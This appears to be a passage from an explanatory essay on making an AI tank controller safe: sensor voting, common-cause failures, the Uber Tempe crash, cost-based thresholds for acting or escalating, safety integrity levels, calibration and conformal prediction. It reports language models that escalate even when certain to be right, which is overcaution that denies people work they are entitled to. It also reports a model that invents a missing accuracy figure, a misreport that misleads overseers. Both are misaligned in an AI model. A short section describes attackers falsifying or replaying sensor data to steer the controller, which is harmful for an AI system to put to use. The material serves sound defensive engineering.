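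He prefers a smoother method by Schmid and Schossmaier. If one sensor may be faulty, it takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end of the sensors' ranges. This gives 3.4 to 3.6 m both before and after the 1 cm change. The disadvantage is a somewhat wider range. With three equally accurate sensors, the method gives the median plus or minus the sensors' error, which is a fairly good argument for using the median.

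### How many sensors are enough

A majority vote needs at least 2*f* + 1 sensors to outvote *f* faulty ones, so it needs three sensors to outvote one. That number is enough if a single reliable computer does the voting and can detect any range that is too wide.

If a faulty sensor can report a range of any width, Marzullo shows that 3*f* + 1 sensors are needed to keep the answer as precise as a working sensor's reading. Suppose the tank's bad sensor reports 0 to 4 m instead of 2.0 to 2.2 m. Every level from 3.4 to 3.7 m then lies in at least two ranges, so the answer is 30 cm wide, although each working sensor's range is only 20 cm wide. Adding a fourth sensor that reads 3.55 m narrows the answer to 3.45 to 3.65 m, because a level must now lie in at least three of the four ranges.

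The 3*f* + 1 rule also applies when several computers must agree by exchanging unsigned messages and a faulty one can send different values to different computers. Suppose computer A receives 3.5 m from B, while C reports receiving 2.1 m from B. With only three computers, A can't determine whether B sent two different values or C is misreporting. A fourth computer makes it possible to resolve the conflict.

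Three sensors are enough to tolerate one fault because the tank has one voting computer, and its software gives every reading the same 20 cm range.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

A controller can also compare each new reading with the value it predicts from the last one. The Kalman filter, a standard way of combining predictions with measurements, does this in five steps. Suppose the standard deviation of the error is 3 cm for the filter's prediction and 5 cm for a sensor's reading.

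1. Predict the level from the last estimate and the flows. Say the prediction is 3.50 m.
2. Subtract the prediction from the new reading. A reading of 3.60 m is 10 cm too high.
3. Work out how large a difference to expect. Independent errors combine as √(3² + 5²), or about 5.8 cm.
4. Divide the actual difference by the expected one. The result is 10 / 5.8 = 1.7, and a common rule accepts anything up to 3.
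5. Move the estimate part of the way towards an accepted reading. The share is 3² / (3² + 5²), or about 26%, so the new estimate is 3.53 m.

The filter rejects a reading *z* if (*z* − *x*)² / (*P* + *R*) is greater than 9, where *x* is the prediction and *P* and *R* are the squares of the two typical errors. The reading of 2.1 m differs from the prediction by 24 times the expected amount, so the filter rejects it.

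This test does not detect slow drift. If the tank's only sensor drifted upwards by 1 mm a minute, each reading would be only a few millimetres from the prediction, because the estimate would drift too. After a day, the estimate would be wrong by 1.4 m. Comparing the sensor with two good ones would reveal the drift in under four hours if all three had started in agreement.

The test can also reject good readings when the prediction is wrong. If the outflow stops and the filter doesn't allow for it, all three sensors will soon read higher than predicted. When several sensors differ from the prediction in the same direction, engineers should suspect the prediction first.

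Measuring the flows into and out of the tank makes the prediction more reliable. Marzullo points out that a sensor doesn't have to measure the quantity of interest directly, since software can calculate a temperature from a pressure reading using a gas law. Similarly, flow meters on the tank's inlet and outlet can provide another estimate of the level.

Suppose all three sensors agreed on 3.0 m ten minutes ago, and the inlet valve has since been stuck at 2 m³ per minute. The tank has gained 10 m³, so the level should be 3.5 m. Even with the valve shut, the level would have taken 18 minutes to fall to 2.1 m.

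The flow meters are much less useful over long periods. If the outlet meter reads 2% low, the calculated level rises by an extra 1 mm a minute, or 6 cm an hour. Software has to restart the calculation regularly from a level the sensors agree on.

### How common causes weaken redundancy

Suppose each level sensor has a probability *q* = 0.01 of being faulty when the controller needs it. If the faults are independent, the probability that exactly two sensors fail is 3*q*²(1 − *q*), and the probability that all three fail is *q*³. Together these give the chance that two-out-of-three voting fails:

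3*q*² − 2*q*³ = 0.0003 − 0.000002, or about 0.0003

That is more than thirty times better than one sensor. The figure slightly understates the median's reliability, because two faulty sensors may err in opposite directions and leave the good reading in the middle.

Voting also balances two kinds of error: missing a high level and falsely showing one. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of each.

| The alarm sounds when | Chance of missing a high level | Chance of a false alarm |
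|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor reads high | 0.000001 | 0.03 |
| At least two read high | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| All three read high | 0.03 | 0.000001 |

All these figures assume that the sensors fail independently. In practice, the same frost can block every sensor, and a technician can calibrate all of them against the same faulty gauge. Ice probably affected several airspeed probes at once on Air France flight 447. Such an event is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

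Engineers often estimate what share of each sensor's faults comes from common causes. If the share is 5% and each sensor's failure probability *q* is 0.01, a common cause makes all three sensors fail together with probability 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part of *q* is then 0.0095, for which the voting formula gives about 0.0003. The total failure probability is about 0.0008, roughly two-thirds of it from common causes.

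Adding more identical sensors hardly helps. With five sensors and a majority vote, the probability of failure is still about 0.0005, because extra copies don't prevent common-cause failures. Keeping three sensors but cutting the share of failures with a common cause from 5% to 1% would lower the probability to about 0.0004. For the tank, that might mean replacing one float with a radar gauge on a different power supply.

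The flight computers on Flight 72 shared a weakness in their software. Two teams wrote the programs for the two channels of each main flight computer, but the ATSB says they worked from the same specification, so both channels processed the spikes in the same way. Another computer took over after the first upset, but the aircraft pitched down again less than three minutes later with that computer in control.

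### Deliberately falsified signals

An attacker can cause a common-cause failure on purpose, and the probabilities of accidental faults are little help in predicting when that will happen. An attacker who controls one of the tank's three sensors can move the median only between the two good readings, but controlling a second lets them choose the level that the AI controller acts on.

A recording of yesterday's readings would also pass the range, rate and frozen-value checks. Time stamps that an attacker can't forge would reveal the replay. So would separately wired flow meters, if they showed the tank filling while the recorded level fell. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that attackers can bypass safety measures by manipulating the data that AI systems use. An extra sensor on the same compromised network gives little protection against this.

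### When sensors disagree about what an object is

A driving system may have to identify an object from a camera image, radar echoes and lidar distances measured with laser pulses. If the three results are "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", the system has no middle value to choose.

A system can settle conflicts by majority vote, but the votes may not be independent. Suppose, for illustration, that two learned models each miss 1% of pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would miss 0.01% of pedestrians. If half of each model's misses involve the same unusual cases, both miss about 0.5%, fifty times as many. Models trained on similar data can easily miss the same cases, for example if few of the training examples show someone pushing a bicycle across a road at night. Using a different kind of sensor won't necessarily fix that.

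On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was doing just that. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident report, lists how the system classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Not moving |
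| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between not moving and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system recorded no sensor failures. The trouble arose because each time the software changed the object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict a path. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that something was moving sideways towards the car's lane. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

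To slow down, the car only had to determine that something solid was moving into its path, not what the object was. It reached that conclusion 4.4 seconds after first detecting the object. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risks of the software's known limitations.

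### When the disagreement lasts

Many conflicts disappear within a sample or two, so software often waits before reacting. When Uber's system detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over, because the company feared false alarms. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. Braking immediately would not have avoided the crash within the system's braking limits, but the car could have begun to slow down sooner.

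Any waiting time counts against the process safety time. For the tank, two good sensors can differ by up to 20 cm, so a larger gap counts as a disagreement. If the software compares the readings every minute and rejects a sensor after three disagreements in a row, the water can rise 30 cm at full inflow in those three minutes. That rise is acceptable when the water is at 2 m but not at 3.6 m, where it would use up most of the remaining space.

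During the wait, the controller can allow for the possibility that the median is wrong. Suppose two sensors read 2.4 m and the third reads 3.8 m. The median of 2.4 m is probably right, but if the third sensor is right, full inflow will make the tank overflow in two minutes. Shutting the inlet for three minutes lowers the water by only 15 cm, so it makes sense to shut it first and investigate afterwards. If the third sensor reads 0.3 m instead, the cautious choice is to keep some water flowing in while checking whether the other two sensors are stuck.

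Once the software rejects a sensor, the tank no longer has the three working sensors that its operational design domain (ODD) requires, so the AI controller must stop choosing the inflow. The owners could instead set tighter limits for running on two sensors, but there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the two is faulty, and if they disagree, there is no majority to settle which is right.

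A rejected sensor shouldn't rejoin the vote just because its readings look normal again, since intermittent faults can disappear and return. The Qantas data unit, for example, worked normally after a restart. The A330's computers kept a rejected unit out for the rest of the flight, which was a sensible design, but they didn't warn the crew. For the tank, the operator should get a message as soon as the software rejects a sensor, with all three readings and the flow meters' estimate.

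Someone then has to find out which reading is right. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including human senses. For a water tank, that can mean climbing a ladder and looking inside.

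## Choosing the confidence needed to act

The tank's sensors all read a level of 2.6 m, and the AI controller proposes an inflow of 2 m³ per minute. It estimates a 99% probability that this is the right decision. Whether 99% is enough depends on the consequences of a mistake and of asking the operator instead.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong inflow costs the water company an average of £1,000 (*W*), mostly in call-outs, and a referral costs £5 (*R*) in operator time. Let *p* be the controller's confidence.

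1. If the controller acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *W*.
2. If it refers the decision and the operator always gets it right, the cost is *R*.
3. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *W* < *R*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − *R*/*W*

Here *W* is 200 times *R*, so the threshold is 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. At 99% confidence, acting costs £10 on average and asking costs £5, so the controller should ask. At 99.8%, acting costs £2 on average, so it should act.

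This is Chow's rule, from Chow's 1970 paper on when a classifier should decline to answer. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) notes that the penalty for declining should be higher than for a correct answer but lower than for a wrong one. For a yes-or-no question, it should also be less than half the penalty for an error, because otherwise a coin toss would do at least as well on average as declining.

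The controller's confidence estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), the threshold is 0.8, and it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96. But an error near the threshold can change the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) show in *Act or Escalate?* that a constant bias in the confidence shifts the effective threshold by the same amount. If the tank's controller overstates its confidence by three percentage points, it starts acting when the true probability is 96.5%, where the expected cost of acting is £35.

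### When the reviewer also makes mistakes

Operators make mistakes too. If the operator gets a fraction *e* of referred decisions wrong, a referral costs *R* + *eW*, and the threshold falls to

1 − *e* − *R*/*W*

With *e* at 1%, the confidence needed to act is 0.985. The controller with 99% confidence should now act, because acting still costs £10 on average, while asking costs £15. A referral is worth less when the reviewer can make mistakes, because it removes only part of the risk.

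*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) uses the same structure, with one term for the expert's errors and another for the penalty for consulting the expert. Without the term for the expert's errors, it reduces to Chow's rule. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that if consulting an expert carries no penalty, the decision depends only on whether the model or the best available expert is more likely to be right.

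*e* should be the operator's error rate on the decisions the controller refers, which are probably harder than average. An operator who gets 1% of all decisions wrong might get 10% of the referred ones wrong, and the threshold would then be 0.895. The rate can also change during a night shift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) lets the human's reliability vary with the case and the time, so the threshold varies too.

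Under this formula, the worse the reviewer, the more decisions the controller makes alone. An operator who approves everything makes exactly the controller's mistakes, so *e* equals 1 − *p* and the formula never recommends a referral. The arithmetic is correct, since such a referral adds only delay, but the company should respond by improving the review or forbidding the action, not by giving the controller more freedom.

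The formula also assumes that the operator's mistakes cost as much as the controller's. If the operator's mistakes are mainly refusals of water the tank could safely have taken, each might cost the company only £100. A referral would then cost £5 plus 1% of £100, or £6, and the threshold would be 0.994.

### Stopping, continuing and waiting

No single confidence threshold suits every action, because *W* and *R* vary between actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a separate cost of declining for each case, which gives each case its own threshold. For the tank, an inflow decision that could cause a £200,000 flood would need a confidence of 1 − 5/200,000, or 0.999975.

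The action with the lower risk may need hardly any confidence at all. Take the earlier conflict in which two sensors read 2.4 m and the third reads 3.8 m. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the third is right, and that shutting the inlet needlessly costs £20. Ignoring the automatic trip, the costs are:

| Action | If the level is 2.4 m | If the level is 3.8 m | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep filling at 2 m³ per minute | £0 | £200,000 | £2,000 |
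| Keep filling and ask the operator | £5 | £200,005 | £2,005 |
| Shut the inlet and ask the operator | £25 | £5 | About £25 |

Shutting the inlet has the lowest expected cost even though it is 99% likely to be unnecessary, and this remains true until the chance of a high level falls below about 1 in 8,000. A rule requiring 99.5% confidence for every command would block this command, and the tank might overflow while the controller collected more evidence.

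Stopping is sometimes riskier than this. A car that brakes hard on a freeway for a plastic bag may cause a rear-end collision, so its software needs stronger evidence before braking than the tank's controller needs before closing a valve. The software still doesn't need 99.5% confidence, because failing to brake for a person is far worse than braking for a bag.

If the process keeps changing while the system waits for an operator, *R* has to include the harm expected during the wait as well as the operator's time. In the table's middle row, water at 3.8 m overflows in four minutes, but the operator takes five to answer. The referral therefore costs £5 more than the mistake it was meant to prevent.

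Designers can reduce the harm from waiting for an operator by specifying what the equipment does until the answer arrives. When the tank's level is 2.4 m, its inflow can drop to the steady rate of 1 m³ per minute for as long as the operator needs, but a moving car has no equivalent setting.

### From errors per decision to failures per hour

A threshold applies to one decision, but safety targets usually apply to hours or years of operation. At one decision a minute, the tank's controller makes 1,440 decisions a day. If 99.5% are correct, about 7 are wrong. (With a threshold of 0.995 and accurate confidence, the real number would be lower, since most decisions would clear the threshold by some margin.)

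Suppose the target is one dangerous failure in a million hours. At one decision a minute, the controller makes 60 million decisions in that time, so if every error is dangerous, it can make at most about 1.7 errors per 100 million decisions. An error rate of 0.5% is 300,000 times too high.

Most errors aren't dangerous, however, and other equipment catches some of those that are:

dangerous failures per hour = decisions per hour × chance of an error × share of errors that are dangerous × chance that nothing stops them

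If one in 10,000 of the controller's errors on the tank is dangerous, the first three terms give 60 × 0.005 × 0.0001 = 0.00003 an hour, or about one dangerous error every 3.8 years. A separate trip that fails one time in 30 reduces that rate to the target. Raising the model's accuracy from 99.5% to 99.9% would cut the rate only fivefold, so most of the improvement has to come from outside the AI controller.

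*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works in the opposite direction, starting from a safety target and deriving the accuracy a model needs. Its example is a camera system that warns pilots when their taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The system is allowed to miss a sign on at most two flights in 10,000. This target is fairly lenient because the pilots are also looking out for signs.

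The system confirms a sign when a neural network detects it in at least six of 12 successive pictures. Pai shows that a detection rate of 90% per picture is enough to meet the target, if each picture is an independent trial. The chance of fewer than six detections is then about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the permitted maximum.

But successive pictures from the same camera are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If glare causes every miss and always spoils all 12 pictures, a network with a 90% detection rate misses one sign in ten. It meets the per-picture requirement but fails 500 times as often as permitted. Pai therefore assumes independence only to set the requirements and calls for tests on realistic, correlated data to check them.

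The seven wrong decisions about the tank each day could cluster in the same way. If they are spread out, each might add 5 cm of unwanted water before the next decision corrects it. Seven in a row could add 35 cm, enough to raise the water from the top of its working range past the high alarm.

Proving a very low failure rate by observation alone is rarely practical. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, the company would need about three million operating hours without a dangerous failure. A single tank would take 342 years to accumulate those hours, and thirty tanks would take more than eleven. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the same difficulty with self-driving cars, where estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data.

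### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for this kind of target. For a function that is rarely needed, such as the tank's trip, the level sets how much the function must reduce the risk. Reducing the risk by a factor of 100 means that the function fails no more than once in every 100 times it is needed. For a function in frequent or constant use, the level sets a rate of dangerous failures per hour.

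| Level | Risk reduction, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

IEC's (2022) overview of the standard gives the example of an accident that would kill one person about every 10 years. A function with a risk reduction of 80, which is in the SIL 1 range, lowers the frequency to about once every 800 years but doesn't make the accident less severe. The tank's trip needs a risk reduction of 30, which is also in the SIL 1 range.

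Omron's *How Do The Requirements Of IEC 61508 Change* points out that the standard doesn't set a level for any particular application. Engineers have to work out the level from the risk, as with the tank.

Confidence scores are not equivalent to these figures, so a model with 99% confidence does not count as SIL 2. A confidence score describes a single output, while a SIL describes how a function performs over its working life. The SIL also covers the whole chain from the sensor through the logic to the valve, because a correct decision to shut the inlet doesn't help if the valve has seized.

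According to the IEC, SILs exist mainly because of systematic failures, meaning faults such as a wrong specification or a software bug, which don't occur at random like a worn-out part. It cites a study of 34 control-system incidents in which the specification was the primary cause in 44% of cases. More than 60% of the failures were already present when the systems entered service. The equipment maker ABB says that to show a function meets its SIL, engineers therefore need evidence about its architecture and design quality as well as a failure-rate calculation. A model can report 99.9% confidence and follow its specification perfectly even if the specification omits the possibility that the outflow stops.

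Aviation handles software in a similar way. Pai explains that aviation guidelines set failure probabilities for hardware but require software to be developed with a certain rigour, and that there is still no settled way to set targets for learned components.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) quotes a Siemens example of an emergency stop whose control electronics have a dangerous failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. The tank's controller, at 99.5% correctness, makes 0.3 errors per hour, which is 60 million times that rate. The comparison is not exact, because few of the controller's errors are dangerous.

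### Percentage thresholds in practice

A detailed example of fixed percentages comes from Cherifi (2026), in *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management*. The proposed system uses language models to diagnose and repair faults in car chargers:

| Confidence | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0.90 or more | Acts and records the action |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | Acts and notifies the operator |
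| 0.70 to 0.85 | Recommends an action and waits up to four hours for approval |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | Passes the case to a human with full details |
| Below 0.50 | Requires a human expert |

Cherifi proposes setting the limit on autonomous action at the lowest confidence threshold that keeps failures below a chosen rate. But the paper doesn't derive its round-number thresholds from the consequences of errors and referrals.

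Under Chow's rule, letting the system act alone at a confidence of 0.85 or higher is justified only if the loss from a wrong action is less than seven times the loss from a referral, assuming the reviewer is perfect. If the reviewer is wrong 6% of the time, the false-positive rate Cherifi gives for human experts, the limit rises to about eleven times. A threshold of 0.85 could be reasonable for retrying a failed connection, but it would be far too lax for switching high-voltage equipment, which Cherifi bars the system from doing at any level of confidence. Ending a driver's charging session always needs human confirmation.

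In tests on 18,000 labelled incidents, the system resolved 78% by itself, with a false-positive rate of 3.8%. Cherifi says a network of 10,000 stations has 500 incidents a day. If the 3.8% applies to the system's own actions, it would make about 15 mistaken repairs a day on such a network. Cherifi, whose firm develops the system, ran all the tests alone under controlled conditions.

Other proposals don't use percentages. Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, divides factory decisions into "proceed", "pause" and "escalate" according to their risk and novelty. He argues that the people who run the plant should set the boundaries, because software suppliers don't know the consequences of a missed or needless escalation there. Panigrahi co-founded a software supplier, so this advice doesn't favour his own side. The review *Externalization in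 LLM Agents* (2026) lists low confidence as one common reason for an agent to stop and ask, alongside irreversible operations and sensitive data.

A confidence percentage also has to refer to the action being considered. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of heating and cooling research, warns that a model can label faults almost perfectly and still reason unreliably about their causes. A controller that is 99% sure a pump has failed may be much less sure that starting the spare is the right response. The review found four papers in which a language model issued low-risk commands, such as comfort settings, by itself, but none in which a model ran safety-critical equipment without human oversight.

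A language model behaves as though it has a confidence threshold even if nobody sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction would be. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would act rather than escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 91% for GPT-5-nano and above 100% for two models, meaning that those two would usually escalate even when certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. These are office tasks and some of the models are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to a plant.

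Telling the models that an error was four times as bad as a referral, which makes the correct threshold 75%, helped only partly. GPT-5-mini chose correctly between acting and asking 65% of the time at first, and 87% with this information and more reasoning. Further training to write out the expected-cost calculation brought a different model, Qwen3.5-9B, to almost 100%. But without the accuracy figure, Qwen3.5-9B made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Ordinary software can compare a supplied probability with a threshold without any training, so there is little reason to leave that step to the language model.

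### Fixed or cost-based thresholds

Fixed thresholds are easy to audit. An inspector can search the tank's records for any action taken at a confidence below 0.995 without reconstructing what the company thought a flood would cost that day. Operators can also learn what to expect. The inputs to a cost-based rule are hard to get. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) contains the objections that Chow's rule needs exact probabilities, which nobody has, and that the costs are usually unknown in practice.

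Uncertainty about costs is a weaker objection than it seems, because a fixed threshold also implies a ratio of costs. Choosing 0.90 means treating an error as ten times as bad as a referral, even if nobody has considered that ratio. Writing the costs down lets other people challenge them. For example, the owner of the building next to the tank might notice that the water company had counted its own repairs but not the damage to the flooded basement.

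Rough cost estimates can still give a useful threshold. If the true cost of a wrong inflow is between £500 and £2,000, the threshold lies between 0.99 and 0.9975. The company can pick the stricter figure and see how many extra referrals it causes. When an error could kill someone, the cost is much harder to agree on, and the resulting threshold may be too high for any test to confirm. Banning the action, as Cherifi does for high-voltage switching, is more honest in that case than requiring a threshold of 0.999999.

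Recalculating the threshold during operation is also risky. When the operator is busy with another emergency, a referral takes longer and *R* rises. If it rises from £5 to £50, the threshold falls from 0.995 to 0.95, so the controller can act with less confidence while nobody is watching it. The water company can avoid this by calculating a threshold for each action in advance, recording the costs used, and keeping the threshold fixed until someone reviews those costs.

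## Testing whether a confidence figure can be trusted

The tank's threshold of 0.995 works only if decisions that the AI controller rates at 99.5% are right 99.5% of the time. The water company can check this before letting the controller operate the valve. For example, the controller could record 1,000 decisions without carrying them out while operators run the tank, and engineers could later work out which ones were right.

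### Calibration

A confidence figure is calibrated if, among all outputs with a stated confidence of *p*, a share *p* are correct. To test this, the engineers group the decisions by stated confidence:

| Average stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 600 | 582 | 0.97 | 0.025 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
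| 0.70 | 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of decisions in each group:

ECE = 0.6 × 0.025 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.03

The small gap in the top row matters because those are the only decisions on which the controller acts alone. It got 18 of those 600 decisions wrong, when its stated confidence implied three errors. At £1,000 per wrong inflow, acting alone cost an average of £30 per decision, while asking the operator would have cost £5.

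The result also depends on how the tester divides the confidence figures into groups. *LoHoSearch* (2026), a test of search agents, uses five equal ranges of confidence, while *ICMAPE* (2026), on agents that explore together, uses ten. Five equal ranges would merge the tank's first three rows and hide the sixfold error at the top. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, warn that the choice of groups can change which method ranks best.

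Calibrated confidence figures can still be useless for finding mistakes. The controller got 912 of the 1,000 decisions right, so if it had stated 91.2% every time, its ECE would have been zero, but the figure would not have helped anyone find the 88 wrong decisions. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct decision had a higher confidence than every wrong one.

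### Correcting the figures

Temperature scaling reduces overconfident figures using a single number, *T*, fitted to past decisions. For a right-or-wrong question, it raises the odds to the power 1/*T*. A confidence of 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1. With *T* = 1.5, the odds fall to about 34 to 1, or 97.2%, which is close to the 97% observed. But the same *T* also lowers a confidence of 70%, which was already correct, to 64%.

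Temperature scaling also fails when conditions change, because *T* was fitted to the old data. If ice makes the controller's highest-confidence decisions right only 90% of the time in winter, temperature scaling still turns 99.5% into 97.2%. It also does not help tell good decisions from bad ones, since it leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged.

An ensemble uses several models and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. But models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, for example when the tank's outflow stops.

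*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of false agreement among three language models that predicted whether coding attempts would succeed. The models agreed on 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Out-of-distribution monitors, which flag inputs unlike the training data, can warn that the confidence figures may no longer apply. But they miss changes that leave the inputs looking normal. For example, if engineers fit a new inlet valve that passes 20% more water for the same command, the readings look the same as before when the system chooses a command, but the right command is now different.

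A learned detector can also fail on the unfamiliar cases it is meant to catch. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) tested software that identifies how a robot is failing. One version classified the failure correctly 54.3% of the time on tasks like those in its training, but 21.7% of the time on new tasks, close to the 20% expected from random guessing.

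### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction leaves the model's confidence figures alone. It uses past cases to work out how many options to keep open. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied it to language models that plan a robot's actions. For the tank, it would use 99 past decisions that the controller never saw in training and whose right answers the engineers know:

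1. For each past decision, subtract the confidence that the controller gave to the right answer from 1. If it gave the right answer 98%, the score is 0.02. If it gave the right answer 15%, the score is 0.85.
2. Choose a target, say 95%. Sort the scores from low to high and take number (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95 (rounding up if necessary). Suppose that score is 0.85.
3. For a new decision, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15. These options form the prediction set.
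4. If exactly one option remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask the operator.

Suppose the controller assigns 70% confidence to an inflow of 2 m³ per minute, 24% to 1 m³ per minute and 6% to shutting the valve. The first two options remain, so the operator chooses between them. If the figures were 90%, 7% and 3%, only the first would remain and the controller would act on it.

The coverage guarantee is that the prediction set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 95%. If the new case is like the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95. The argument doesn't require accurate confidence figures, but a poor model leaves more options in the set, so human help is needed more often.

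However, the 95% guarantee applies to all decisions together, so misses can be more common in some kinds of decision. Suppose 400 of 1,000 decisions leave only one option, which the controller carries out alone, and all 50 misses fall among them. The controller is then wrong 12.5% of the time when it acts alone, yet the guarantee still holds. The misses could also cluster at high water levels, where they matter most.

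### Why feedback breaks the guarantee

Conformal prediction assumes that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new ones together would not change their probabilities. A controller breaks this assumption because its actions affect later cases. For example, the tank's level at 10:01 depends on the inflow the controller chose at 10:00.

The controller also changes which cases come up. If operators kept the water near 2 m when they collected the 99 examples, but the controller tends to keep it near 2.7 m, it will make many decisions close to the upper limit, where there are few examples. Updating the controller can change the mix of cases again. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore adds a margin to the old threshold after each update. The size of the margin depends on an assumed limit on how much the new controller's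 behaviour can differ from the old one's.

Ren and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating a whole task as one example, since the steps within a task depend on each other but separate tasks need not. They score each task by the lowest confidence that the model gave to any correct step. Controlling a tank is a continuous task with no natural end. The company could count each day as one example, but it would need 99 days of data, and neighbouring days often have similar weather and demand.

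*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes two adaptive approaches. One reweights past examples to match a change in the mix of cases. If decisions at high levels rise from 5% of cases to 20%, each high-level example counts four times as much. This requires knowing how the mix has changed, which is difficult with many measurements. Reweighting can't help if the old data contains no high-level examples.

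The other approach reacts to mistakes. Adaptive conformal inference, proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, works with unknown shifts that vary over time, as *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) notes. After each decision, it updates the allowed miss rate α:

new α = old α + γ × (target − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the prediction set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't. With a target of 0.05 and a step size γ of 0.01, one miss lowers α from 0.05 to 0.0405, so the next set keeps more options. Each success raises α by 0.0005.

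Over a long period, this brings the average miss rate close to 5%. But someone has to establish the right answer after each decision, and the method responds only after an error. It also counts a flood as one miss, just like a few centimetres of unwanted water.

### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, the system that Ren and colleagues built at Princeton and Google DeepMind, turns planning into a multiple-choice question. A language model lists four possible next steps, and software adds "an option not listed here". The model rates the options, conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones, and a person chooses if more than one remains.

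In 50 trials, a robot arm using KnowNo sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. The target success rate was 75%. KnowNo chose a correct plan in 76% of trials and completed the task in 74%. It requested help on 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method with the same planning success rate needed help on 72% of steps. Without help, the robot completed 38% of the tasks.

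The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out the chosen action and that the person answers correctly. In a second experiment, in an office kitchen, KnowNo planned correctly 87% of the time, above the 85% target, but completed only 76% of the tasks. For the tank, the guarantee would cover the choice of inflow but not a failure caused by a seized valve.

Asking for help on 58% of steps would overload an operator with thirty tanks. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced requests for help by training a small language model to narrow each decision to fewer options. In a simulated grid world with a 95% target, requests fell from 12.7% of steps with ordinary training to 9.7%, while the success rate with help stayed at 98.7%. The proportional reduction was smaller at higher targets. At 85%, requests fell from 3.7% to 1.0%, but at 96% they fell only from 14.4% to 13.3%.

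Wang and colleagues also tested the robot on 80 missions with different objects and a different layout, without recalibrating. The success rate with help was 98.1%, above the 95% target, even though the guarantee no longer applied. This is encouraging, but the robot still had the same six actions and four kinds of task.

Other researchers use conformal thresholds to stop a robot that is about to fail. *SAFE* (2025) estimates the risk of failure from the internal values of a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. It sets its alarm threshold using successful runs, so its guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, which would usually matter more to an infrastructure operator.

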